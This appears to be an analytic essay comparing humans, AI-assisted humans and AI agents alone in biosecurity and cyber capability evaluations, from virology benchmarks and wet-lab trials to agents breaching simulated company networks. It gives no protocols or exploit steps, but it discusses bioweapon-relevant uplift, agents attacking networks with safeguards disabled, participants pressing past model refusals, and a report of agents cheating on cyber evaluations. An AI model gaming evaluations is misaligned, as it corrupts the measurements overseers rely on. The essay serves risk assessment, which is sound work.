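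Checking an answer improves it only if the person can tell a right answer from a wrong one. One participant noticed that Claude and Gemini contradicted each other and did outside research to find out which was right. That is sensible, but it is hard for someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Another participant, who worked without AI, wrote that the available sources were far too complex to understand. Those sources would presumably have been just as hard to use for checking an AI's answers.

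Under strict marking, a novice who wrongly changes a small share of the AI's judgments can lose a large share of its right answers, because one bad change makes the whole question wrong. Suppose the AI has judged all ten statements in a question correctly, and a novice checking them has a 5% chance of wrongly changing each one. The chance that all ten stay correct is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With four statements, it is 81%.

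The novices were overconfident as well as too skeptical of the AI. When people with AI said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people without AI. They seem to have had trouble telling which answers deserved confidence. Deferring more to the AI would have raised their scores here, because its answers were usually better, but it would only partly fix that problem.

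The percentages for how people behaved are rough. Those for participants with AI are all fractions of 77, although only 57 people took part, so the researchers probably counted some people more than once across benchmarks. The same applies to the finding that 89.6% had little difficulty with the models' safeguards. That figure also includes everyone whose written notes didn't mention difficulty, and some of them may have had difficulty without writing it down.

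The study may understate what a motivated person could do. Participants earned $28 or $50 an hour with no bonus for right answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gave them little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little reason to keep working on a hard problem. On most benchmarks, the scores of people with AI kept improving as they spent longer on a task, while the scores of people without it hardly changed.

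The comparison may also understate what the AI can do alone. On the question benchmarks, the models answered from a single prompt, while people had hours to search and compare. Better elicitation would probably have made synergy more negative.

The models have also improved greatly since then. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 halfway through the study, but only 11% of participants used it, and it made no significant difference. In tests described below, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 alone on the Virology Capabilities Test, about twice what novices with AI scored in 2025. Nobody has published results for novices using that model, and they might also do much better.

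Scale Labs, which ran the study with the biosecurity organization SecureBio, concluded that "model capability alone does not determine risk" and called for more interactive tests with real users. Such tests make sense for assessing assisted misuse. But on the molecular biology test, replacing the AI-alone score with the score of users working with the AI would have made the AI look about half as capable as it was.

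### Biologists and agents writing a protocol

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes a trial with people who knew much more biology. The participants had PhD-level training but no background in biological weapons or defense. They had 16 hours over three days to write a complete protocol for a difficult, previously published virology procedure. Graders used a 96-point scoring guide with 18 checks for critical failures, any of which would make the whole procedure fail.

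Six biologists had only the internet, ten also had the older model Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview. In a fourth arm, Mythos Preview did the task alone as an agent five times. Anthropic used a version of Mythos Preview without the usual safety training, so refusals were less likely to distort its scores the way they did in Zhang and colleagues' design task.

Biologists with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the agent runs averaged 4.0. Fewer failures are better, so synergy was slightly negative, at −0.3. Biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than those with only the internet, so augmentation was positive. Biologists with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures.

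A difference of 0.3 failures means very little with groups this small. Anthropic reports that the agent runs each had three to five failures, which suggests a standard deviation of about one. If the biologists varied by a similar amount, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.4 fewer failures for the agents to 0.8 more. Reliably detecting a true difference of 0.3 would take about 175 people and 175 agent runs. Agent runs are fairly cheap, but even an unlimited number wouldn't make up for having only 12 biologists.

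An earlier Anthropic trial shows how much these averages can vary. Ten biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, one fewer than the group that later had the newer Opus 4.6. The earlier group could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped, but the difference could also be noise.

The agent's ranking is a little more informative. All five runs scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview. If the agent and the biologists were equally good, all five runs would beat at least half of the biologists only about 7% of the time, ignoring ties. This is weak evidence that the agent was more consistent than the biologists. No run matched the best biologist, whose protocol had two critical failures.

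Anthropic added the agent arm to test whether people failed because they used the model badly. If so, an agent with more tools and no human user should have done much better. It didn't, which suggests that most of the remaining mistakes came from the model's limits rather than how the biologists used it. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues' novices often fell well short of the best AI alone.

The biologists' training is one likely reason for the difference between the trials, since they could recognize some of the model's mistakes and were less likely to reject good advice. The task may be another, because a protocol has many parts and making one worse doesn't lose credit for the others, whereas one wrong change to an answer on a strictly marked multiple-choice question loses all the credit.

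Every protocol, whether from the biologists or the AI agent, had critical failures, and all scored zero on the strictest measure, which is whether the whole procedure could work as written. A lower failure count still shows progress, but a drop from 4.3 failures to 4.0 doesn't bring anyone close to a working protocol. Anthropic adds that even a perfect protocol would be difficult to carry out.

Anthropic had decided that the result would count as notable if biologists with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures. This threshold applied only to the assisted group. If the agents working alone had averaged one failure and the biologists three, the result would not have counted as notable, even though the agents' average was below 1.8.

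In Anthropic's second trial with Mythos Preview, ten biologists wrote detailed plans for a biological catastrophe and outside experts judged them. All the plans had serious gaps. Anthropic notes that models working as agents had such shortcomings too, but it gives no separate score for the agents, so we can't calculate synergy.

### Biologists paired with AI specialists

When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 two months later, it dropped the virology protocol trial, including its agent arm. By then the company was already treating its models as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and had put protections in place. Another trial on a published procedure would probably not have changed that decision. The harder question was whether a model could replace the few world-leading specialists that a team would need to develop a new kind of weapon.

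To study this safely, Anthropic gave participants a beneficial task, which was to design a strategy for protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six PhD-level biologists each worked with a specialist in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours. Three of the biologists specialized in plant diseases, and the other three were general microbiologists.

Two of the three generalist pairs outscored all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic considered this its strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might be able to replace specialists, because access to the model seemed to cancel out the difference in knowledge. With six pairs, though, this could easily be luck, since generalists would take the top two places 20% of the time if specialist knowledge made no difference.

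Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, with two specialist pairs and three generalist pairs. This time, Anthropic reports, the specialists scored slightly higher overall. But the graders couldn't reliably tell which group a submission came from, and the best generalist pair beat one specialist pair on every measure. The two exercises suggest that specialists had at most a modest advantage when everyone had the model.

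Pairing biologists with AI specialists is a good way to reduce the losses seen in Zhang and colleagues' study. Someone who uses language models well can get better answers from them, and the biologist can judge those answers. The pairing is also more realistic for a well-resourced group, which could recruit people with both kinds of skill. But every pair included an AI specialist, so we can't tell from the exercises how much the specialist added.

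They also don't show how much the biologist added. Generalists and specialists might score about the same because the model gives a generalist the knowledge they lack, while the generalist still makes many of the important decisions. Or they might score the same because the model does almost all of the work. Something similar happened in chess, where players' own ratings stopped predicting their results once everyone had a strong engine. An AI-alone arm would help separate these explanations, but neither exercise seems to have had one.

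Some evidence suggests that expertise still helped. In the September exercise, specialists noticed a trade-off between different forms of disease resistance that the model hadn't pointed out. In Anthropic's other tests of Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its mistakes, while others carried them into their plans. The model also tended to present optimistic plans and revise them only when someone objected. An agent working alone would have nobody to object, so synergy could well be positive on this kind of open-ended work.

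Users may misjudge how much an AI helps them. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most in the areas they knew least about. One of them cautioned that this impression may be partly because people have trouble recognizing errors outside their own field.

Anthropic's claims about time saved need similar care. Graders estimated that what the pairs did in 16 hours with Mythos 5 would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. In the September exercise, seven of nine participants said they couldn't have completed the task without the model. Both claims are opinions, and no group did the task without AI. The software developers in METR's trial were badly wrong about how much time AI had saved them, even though they were judging their own work.

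### Which comparisons are missing

Anthropic rarely tests people and models on the same task. The table lists how many people, pairs or AI runs each evaluation reports for each of the three scores needed to calculate synergy.

| Evaluation | Person alone | Assisted person | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology protocol, Mythos Preview | 6 | 12 | 5 runs |
| Chemistry trial, Mythos 5 | 3 | 7 | – |
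| Crop protection, Mythos 5 | – | 6 pairs | – |
| Crop protection, Mythos 5.1 | – | 5 pairs | – |
| RNA sequence design | 57 | – | 8 runs per model |

Only the protocol trial has all three. The chemistry trial can't measure synergy, and it can measure augmentation only imprecisely because its control group had three people. The crop exercises can't measure either.

The RNA task has the opposite gap, since it tests people and models separately but not people using models. Participants receive a small set of RNA sequences with laboratory scores, but aren't told what the scores measure. They predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones to score as high as possible. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, has given the task to 57 people since 2018, all from the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Working alone, Mythos 5.1 beat at least 75% of them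 at design and at least 90% at prediction, on average across its runs. In one of its eight runs, it made better predictions than the best person.

This is strong evidence about AI alone, but the comparison probably doesn't show the most the model can do. Outside reviewers have criticized the task's unequal budgets. People could spend two to three hours on it, while the model had two hours of computing time with its tools and a million tokens (pieces of text, each usually a word or part of a word). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a million output tokens from the next version of the model at $40. Two or three hours of a leading specialist's time would probably cost several times as much.

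Anthropic's results suggest that a larger budget would help. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure in another version of the task, which gave models 24 hours of computing time, two million tokens and eight graded reports from earlier attempts. The reports may explain part of the gain, so we can't tell how much came from the larger budget. But an attacker could spend more than $40, so a test meant to gauge risk should show how the score changes as the budget grows.

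The same critics objected that Anthropic relies on very few experts. Anthropic based its decision that Mythos 5.1 couldn't replace scarce specialists largely on reports from people who had worked with it. Of the three chemistry experts who rated the model, two judged it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a zero, meaning it was no more useful than textbooks or a simple web search. With so few ratings, it is hard to tell whether the third expert had found a real weakness, worked on a harder problem or used the model badly.

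That last possibility matters because Anthropic says that getting the best scientific work out of its models takes considerable skill, even for experts. An expert's low rating, like a novice's low score, may reflect poor elicitation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, again concluded that the model couldn't replace scarce expertise, and cited several of the same weaknesses.

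### Agents using specialized biology models

General language models can also operate biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data such as protein sequences. A novice might not know which tool to use or when to distrust its output. If an agent can make those choices, there is one less reason to involve a trained person.

Anthropic and Dyno tested this with a virus that doesn't cause disease and that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Models had to predict which of 1,000 altered versions of its outer shell would assemble correctly. In one condition, they had to rely on their own reasoning. In another, they could use ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences, and in others they received data to train their own model. They had up to 24 hours and no internet access.

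Mythos 5 and several older Claude models predicted better than a simple application of ESM-2, even when they couldn't use any specialized model. More resources didn't always help. One training set came from a different type of the virus and was potentially misleading. When given that data, several older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, did worse than ESM-2 or their own reasoning alone. Mythos 5 performed about equally well with or without it.

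Anthropic interprets this as a sign of better scientific judgment. The 2005 freestyle chess winners had a similar skill in deciding which engine to trust. The shell-prediction task can't show whether people would still add anything, because no people have done it, with or without AI. It is also only a small part of designing a virus, and the models had a clear question and a single number to maximize. Anthropic's experts found Mythos 5 much weaker at coming up with new ideas and recovering from its own mistakes.

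## Laboratory work that a person must do by hand

The biology tasks in the last section ended with an answer, a plan or a design on a screen. Laboratory work also takes physical skill, such as measuring tiny volumes of liquid or keeping cells free of contamination, and a chatbot can only describe these techniques. AI more than tripled novices' accuracy on Zhang and colleagues' computer tasks, but in the largest trial of hands-on work, it made no clear difference to whether novices completed the work.

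### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions. A random half could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous biology answers.

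The three "core" tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they stand in for the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who checked the results didn't know which participants had access to AI.

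The main measure in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, as did five of the 76 without it. The paper also gives the success rate for each task.

| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 18% | 16% |
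| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This result surprised most of the people who had forecast it. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27% would complete the core tasks with AI and 12% without it. Virologists were furthest off, at 40% with AI and 30% without, and superforecasters were closest, at 16% and 8%.

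The trial's planners were also too optimistic, especially about DNA assembly. They had assumed that 85.5% of people would manage it with AI and 58.5% without.

### What nine successes can show

Only nine people finished all three core tasks, so a little luck could have changed the result. If AI made no difference and 6.6% of novices could finish, a group of 77 would have about five finishers on average, and anything from one to nine would be unsurprising. If AI doubled the success rate, the average would be about ten, and anything from four to 16 would be unsurprising. The AI group had four finishers, which is consistent with either case.

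Hong and colleagues had planned for a 90% chance of detecting the effect they expected. They calculate that, because so few participants finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%.

On the main measure, people with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed as people without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The forecasters' median predictions were 27% with AI and 12% without it, a ratio of 2.25, which is inside that interval. The trial therefore doesn't rule out their estimate of how much AI multiplies a novice's chances, but it does show that they overestimated how often novices with AI would succeed. Four of those 77 novices finished, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to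 13%.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the one for the main measure by coincidence.) A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but AI could still double a novice's chance of success or slightly reduce it. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is about 85%.

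The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, and it assumes that success on one task helps predict success on the others, so 1.42 is only a reasonable guess. Confirming a gain of that size on the full set of core tasks would take roughly 1,200 people in each group.

The benefit of AI is easier to see in partial progress. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed the step in 21 of the 22 comparisons. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people can't reach a late step without passing the early ones, so a group that starts ahead tends to stay ahead. People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

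Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without it. The difference was statistically significant, but the researchers tested only for gains and did not correct for testing several tasks. Still, getting further matters even for people who don't finish, because a real attacker could keep working after eight weeks.

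### Poor technique or poor advice

Lack of hands-on skill probably explains only part of the novices' failure. More than half of those with only the internet succeeded at cell culture, which scientists had expected to depend on skills learned from a mentor. DNA assembly, the one task where the AI group did worse, often went wrong at the planning stage. People with AI requested materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often got the DNA sequences and materials wrong. Better advice would have helped them even if their technique had stayed the same.

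Technique clearly mattered too. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because a video can show how to do the work by hand. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Some participants may also have used the models badly. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, not counting uploads to Claude. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that by mid-2025 the best models were beating experts on questions that paired a photo of a laboratory problem with text a novice might write. Participants who never sent a photo couldn't benefit from this ability.

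People who uploaded more images or used AI more heavily weren't significantly more successful at cell culture. Hong and colleagues see this as evidence against a simple link between using AI more and doing better. The evidence is fairly weak, because people who are stuck ask more questions, which could hide a real benefit.

Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, wrote in a post for METR (2026) that such trials measure a model's ability and its users' skill together. These trials may therefore underestimate how much the model could help people who had learned to use it well. Active Site gave everyone only four hours of AI training before the trial.

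Righetti still thinks the result points to a lower risk than benchmark scores alone had suggested, and the forecasters also lowered their estimates slightly. Parry and colleagues had asked them how likely it was that a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the results. It rose to 0.7% when they imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without.

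### Smaller studies and the missing repeat

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that found more sign of a benefit from AI, but had only ten participants. Staff with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a protein, which took about three days. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three.

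If AI made no difference, chance would produce a first-attempt lead at least that large about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to write a prompt, so the success rates don't measure what novices could do without that help.

The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. While preparing it, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound, and its instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. A model may describe a method well but fail to identify the equipment in use. The red button error seemed to go away with the o1 model, but o1's answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

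Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that studies like this shouldn't aim for statistical significance, because people vary too much and success is too hard to measure. That seems too pessimistic, since Active Site got useful estimates for the tasks that many people completed. Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggested splitting the work into segments and letting people attempt each one even if they failed the one before. This would ease Active Site's problem, because an early failure would no longer remove someone from the rest of the data.

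The UK AI Security Institute reports from its own studies that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This seems to conflict with Active Site's finding about heavy users, but the institute gives no success rates for these tasks and no comparison with people who lacked AI. For written work, it reports that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible laboratory protocol. Writing a protocol is closer to Zhang and colleagues' tasks than to Active Site's.

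Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Active Site trial with 2026 models, so the best evidence on hands-on work is well over a year old. Righetti says the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but argues that finding a skilled team is a bigger obstacle than money. The forecasters expected a success rate of only 7% with AI in a 2026 repeat. Their first forecasts were much too high, so they may have overcorrected.

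Researchers also disagree about how much protection a lack of hands-on skill provides. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in their September review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, conclude that this lack of skill is still a substantial barrier. But they also cite an analysis according to which people overstate the barrier and current models can accurately guide a user through difficult laboratory work. A novice may still be unable to follow accurate guidance, so a new trial would have to test whether novices can. Some critics would prefer to run that trial with experts.

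### Giving the AI someone else's hands

Active Site's trial has no AI-alone arm because a language model can't do laboratory work by hand. By itself it would score zero on every task, so the person alone is always the better baseline. Synergy therefore equals augmentation, which was −1.4 percentage points on the main measure. The AI would score zero only because it has no way to act, and that would change if it could send instructions to a robot or a contract laboratory.

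An AI-alone arm would already be possible for some parts of the work. For example, an agent could submit a list of materials for DNA assembly, and staff could check it as they checked the participants' lists. This would show how many planning mistakes came from the models and how many from the way novices used them.

Two projects have let an AI direct a whole series of laboratory experiments. The table compares how these projects and the Active Site trial divided the work.

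| Part of the work | Active Site trial | Red Queen Bio | Ginkgo Bioworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers |
| Choosing what to try | Novice with AI advice | GPT-5 | GPT-5, using ingredients that staff supplied |
| Handling materials | Novice | Trained scientists | Robots, with staff preparing and loading |
| Interpreting results | Novice with AI advice | GPT-5 | GPT-5 |

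OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes work with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity startup, in which GPT-5 had to improve a standard method for joining pieces of DNA and copying them in bacteria. In each of five rounds, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten versions of the joining step. Scientists carried them out and returned the results, giving no other input except clarifying questions. GPT-5 also proposed 13 versions of the step that puts the DNA into bacteria.

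The best combination produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA. Most of the gain came from a simple change in how the cells were handled, which gave a 36-fold gain by itself. GPT-5's more original idea, a new way of joining the DNA, gave a 2.6-fold gain. Many of the other promising versions did less well when the scientists retested them, as expected when the best results are picked from many single measurements.

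The partners also had a robot carry out one of GPT-5's early protocols. With the robot, the protocol improved on the standard method 2.1-fold, close to the 2.4-fold improvement people achieved, but the robot produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as people did. So the robot was good enough to show which protocol was better, but not to match a person's yield.

### What people still did in the automated laboratory

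Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, went further by connecting GPT-5 to a Boston laboratory where robots do most of the work. It aimed to make a protein more cheaply, using the contents of broken-up cells instead of living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that they tested 29,527 different mixtures over six rounds. Software checked that the robots could carry out each of GPT-5's designs. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

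People made some important decisions during the experiment. When results varied too much between identical samples, Ginkgo's staff changed how they prepared some ingredients. They also bought new ingredients that GPT-5 suggested. After the third round, they switched to a different piece of DNA and improved the cell extract. At the same point, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper that described the previous record. Performance jumped in the next round, but so much had changed at once that it's hard to say how much of the jump was due to GPT-5.

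The comparison with the record has a similar problem, because Smith and colleagues took the $698 figure from the other group's paper instead of testing that group's mixture with their own improved materials. The staff's changes may therefore account for some of the saving. The last two rounds provide better evidence of GPT-5's own contribution, because the cost per gram kept falling after those changes. Before it saw the other group's paper, GPT-5 had also suggested several of the ingredients behind the previous record.

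OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the work still needed human oversight and that the result covers one protein and one production system. Both projects also suited an AI unusually well, because the experiments were quick, each gave a clear number to improve, and a failed one had minor consequences. Neither project seems to have included a comparison in which scientists chose the same number of experiments themselves, so we can't tell whether GPT-5 did better or worse than they would have.

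Other groups have automated work closer to what Active Site's novices did. Chan and colleagues' BioMARS, in which AI agents control a two-armed robot, grew cells about as well as people do by hand. In another study, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote instructions for a robot that then assembled DNA correctly in three test experiments. Participants in Active Site's AI group could also use o4-mini, but only 16% of them succeeded at DNA assembly. The tasks weren't the same, but the novices' results may be a poor guide to what the same model could achieve if a robot or a more skilled person did the lab work.

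No trial has yet tested a novice who plans the work with AI and has someone else carry it out. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls this the next important experiment, because trained staff or robots would remove most of the physical barriers that Active Site's novices faced. A company that runs experiments for customers would still be a barrier, because it can check who they are and what they have ordered, and can refuse dangerous work.

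## Assisted attackers and autonomous agents in cyberattack tests

An agent can carry out every step of a cyberattack because the attack happens entirely on computers, whereas laboratory work needs a person's hands. Researchers have tested both people who attack practice systems with a chatbot's help and agents that attack them alone. In a trial that ended in January 2026, almost nobody completed the harder attacks, even with AI. A few months later, agents running newer models completed all of them in under an hour each. Because the models had also changed, the difference doesn't show how much people held the AI back.

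### The RAND trial

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND, a nonprofit research organization, to measure how much AI helps non-expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a trial of 157 people that began in September 2025. Only half of them could use AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

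Participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity. They had eight hours to work on three attack chains, sequences of steps that make up a full attack. The challenges were "capture the flag" exercises, in which people break into a deliberately vulnerable practice system and prove it by finding a hidden piece of text.

AI raised the completion rate on the easiest chain by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the differences in completion rates weren't statistically significant.

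The trial was small for comparing how much AI helped novices and technical people. If participants had split evenly by skill and by access to AI, each of the four groups would have had about 39 people. The margin of error could then be around 20 points either way for each skill group's gain from AI, and around 30 points for the difference between the two gains. The observed difference was 13 points, so the trial provides only weak evidence that AI helped novices more.

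Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seems to have given them some mix of basic skills and motivation to keep going. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would help on every task.

Onboarding uplift does little to raise completion rates on a long chain, because an attacker has to pass every step and the chances of passing each step multiply together. Suppose a novice without AI has a 50% chance of passing the first step and a 60% chance of passing each later one. The table compares AI that raises only the chance of passing the first step, to 80%, with AI that adds 10 percentage points to the chance of passing every step.

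| Help from AI | Finishes a four-step chain | Finishes a ten-step chain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 0.5% |
| First step only | 17.3% | 0.8% |
| Every step | 20.6% | 2.4% |

Help with the first step produces 1.6 times as many finishers, regardless of the chain's length. Help with every step produces nearly twice as many on the short chain and almost five times as many on the long one. Onboarding could still matter outside a trial if it brings in people who would otherwise have given up. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

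Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't statistically significant either. The comparison includes only people who finished, so if AI helped some slower people finish, it would understate any speedup from AI.

Refusals held some participants back. Half of those with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40% of those (about a fifth of everyone with AI) needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the models' tendency to refuse as well as their knowledge, which is reasonable for judging the products people could use in 2025. It is less informative about attackers who use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. AISI reported in July 2026 that two recent open-weight models were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models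 released four to seven months earlier.

A smaller study, *Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues), found a clearer benefit from AI, though it measured progress rather than completed attacks. It compared novices who had AI-written code with novices who had only the internet. Across 101 attempts by 38 people, those with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). A separate analysis that combined results from the eight tasks was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance that a random assisted novice would do better than a random unassisted one, with an interval from 46% to 72%, which includes the 50% expected if the code made no difference.

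Che and colleagues also found that the weaker performers benefited most, closing 47% of the gap to the top performers on average. Some of that improvement may be due to chance, because people who do unusually badly on one attempt tend to do better on the next, with or without help.

### The same challenges without the participants

RAND's trial had no AI-alone arm, but its researchers later gave the same challenges to AI agents. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes this test, which used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, and model usage for the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers put no meaningful cyber knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only to deal with frozen processes.

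This comparison doesn't measure synergy, because the agents used newer models than the participants had and could run code themselves, whereas the participants had chatbots and did much of the work by hand. If GPT-5 or Opus 4.1 could have finished the harder chains as an agent, the participants were wasting a lot of the AI's ability. If neither could, people may not have been the main obstacle. Nobody seems to have published a test of this, though it would probably cost very little to run.

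Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges in less than an hour. That is plausible, but the researchers who typed the prompts already knew the challenges. A novice might stop the agent too early, steer it the wrong way or fail to notice that it had frozen. In the Oxford trial, people did badly with chatbots that were nearly always right when tested alone. An agent leaves its user fewer decisions to get wrong, so the loss in performance should be smaller here, but confirming that would require a trial of novices using agents.

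One agent saved time and money by building on progress a different model had made in an earlier run. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning that attackers could exploit systems their owners haven't fully repaired. It also means at least one run was easier than the challenge the participants faced.

### Agents alone on simulated company networks

Early in 2026, the International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people, according to TechInformed. Agents lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors, but the report's conclusion was soon out of date.

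AISI tests this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to break into step by step. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of ten attempts. The Decoder reported that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

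*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, an agent would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish 30% of the time, and 98.4% to finish 60% of the time, so a small gain in reliability can double the completion rate. Each version made only ten attempts, though, so the rise from three successes to six between versions could also be luck.

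AISI then built a much harder range called Zero Energy. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). A security company helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no deliberately planted way in.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reported that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run.

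| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded twelve times in a row, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. Even that rate would be a very large change from GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time.

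Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the test conditions favored the models in three ways. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the agents more access at the start than AISI had intended. A real company would have more than 15 hours to notice a typical intrusion by GPT-6 Astra and some intrusions by GPT-6.2 Astra. Measuring how much the extra access helped would require runs without the setup error.

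AISI turned the safeguards off to find out what the models can do. As in the virology protocol trial, this keeps refusals from lowering the AI-alone score. It also means the results don't predict what a member of the public could achieve with the released versions.

Scores also depend on the computing budget. In April, AISI gave agents up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, and they were still improving when they reached that limit, so a bigger budget would probably have raised their scores. Cheating can inflate scores. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so researchers need to check how an agent succeeded before treating the success as evidence of skill.

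### Comparing the RAND and AISI results

RAND's participants mostly failed and AISI's agents succeeded every time, but the tests were too different for a direct comparison.

| | RAND trial | RAND agent runs | AISI's Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | People, half of them with AI | Agents, with help when a process froze | Agents |
| Models | o3, GPT-5, Opus 4.1 and others | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |
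| Task | Three attack chains | The same challenges | A hardened company network |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge | 15.4 hours for the median GPT-6.2 Astra run |
| Refusals | Half of AI users met one | Didn't prevent success | Safeguards off |
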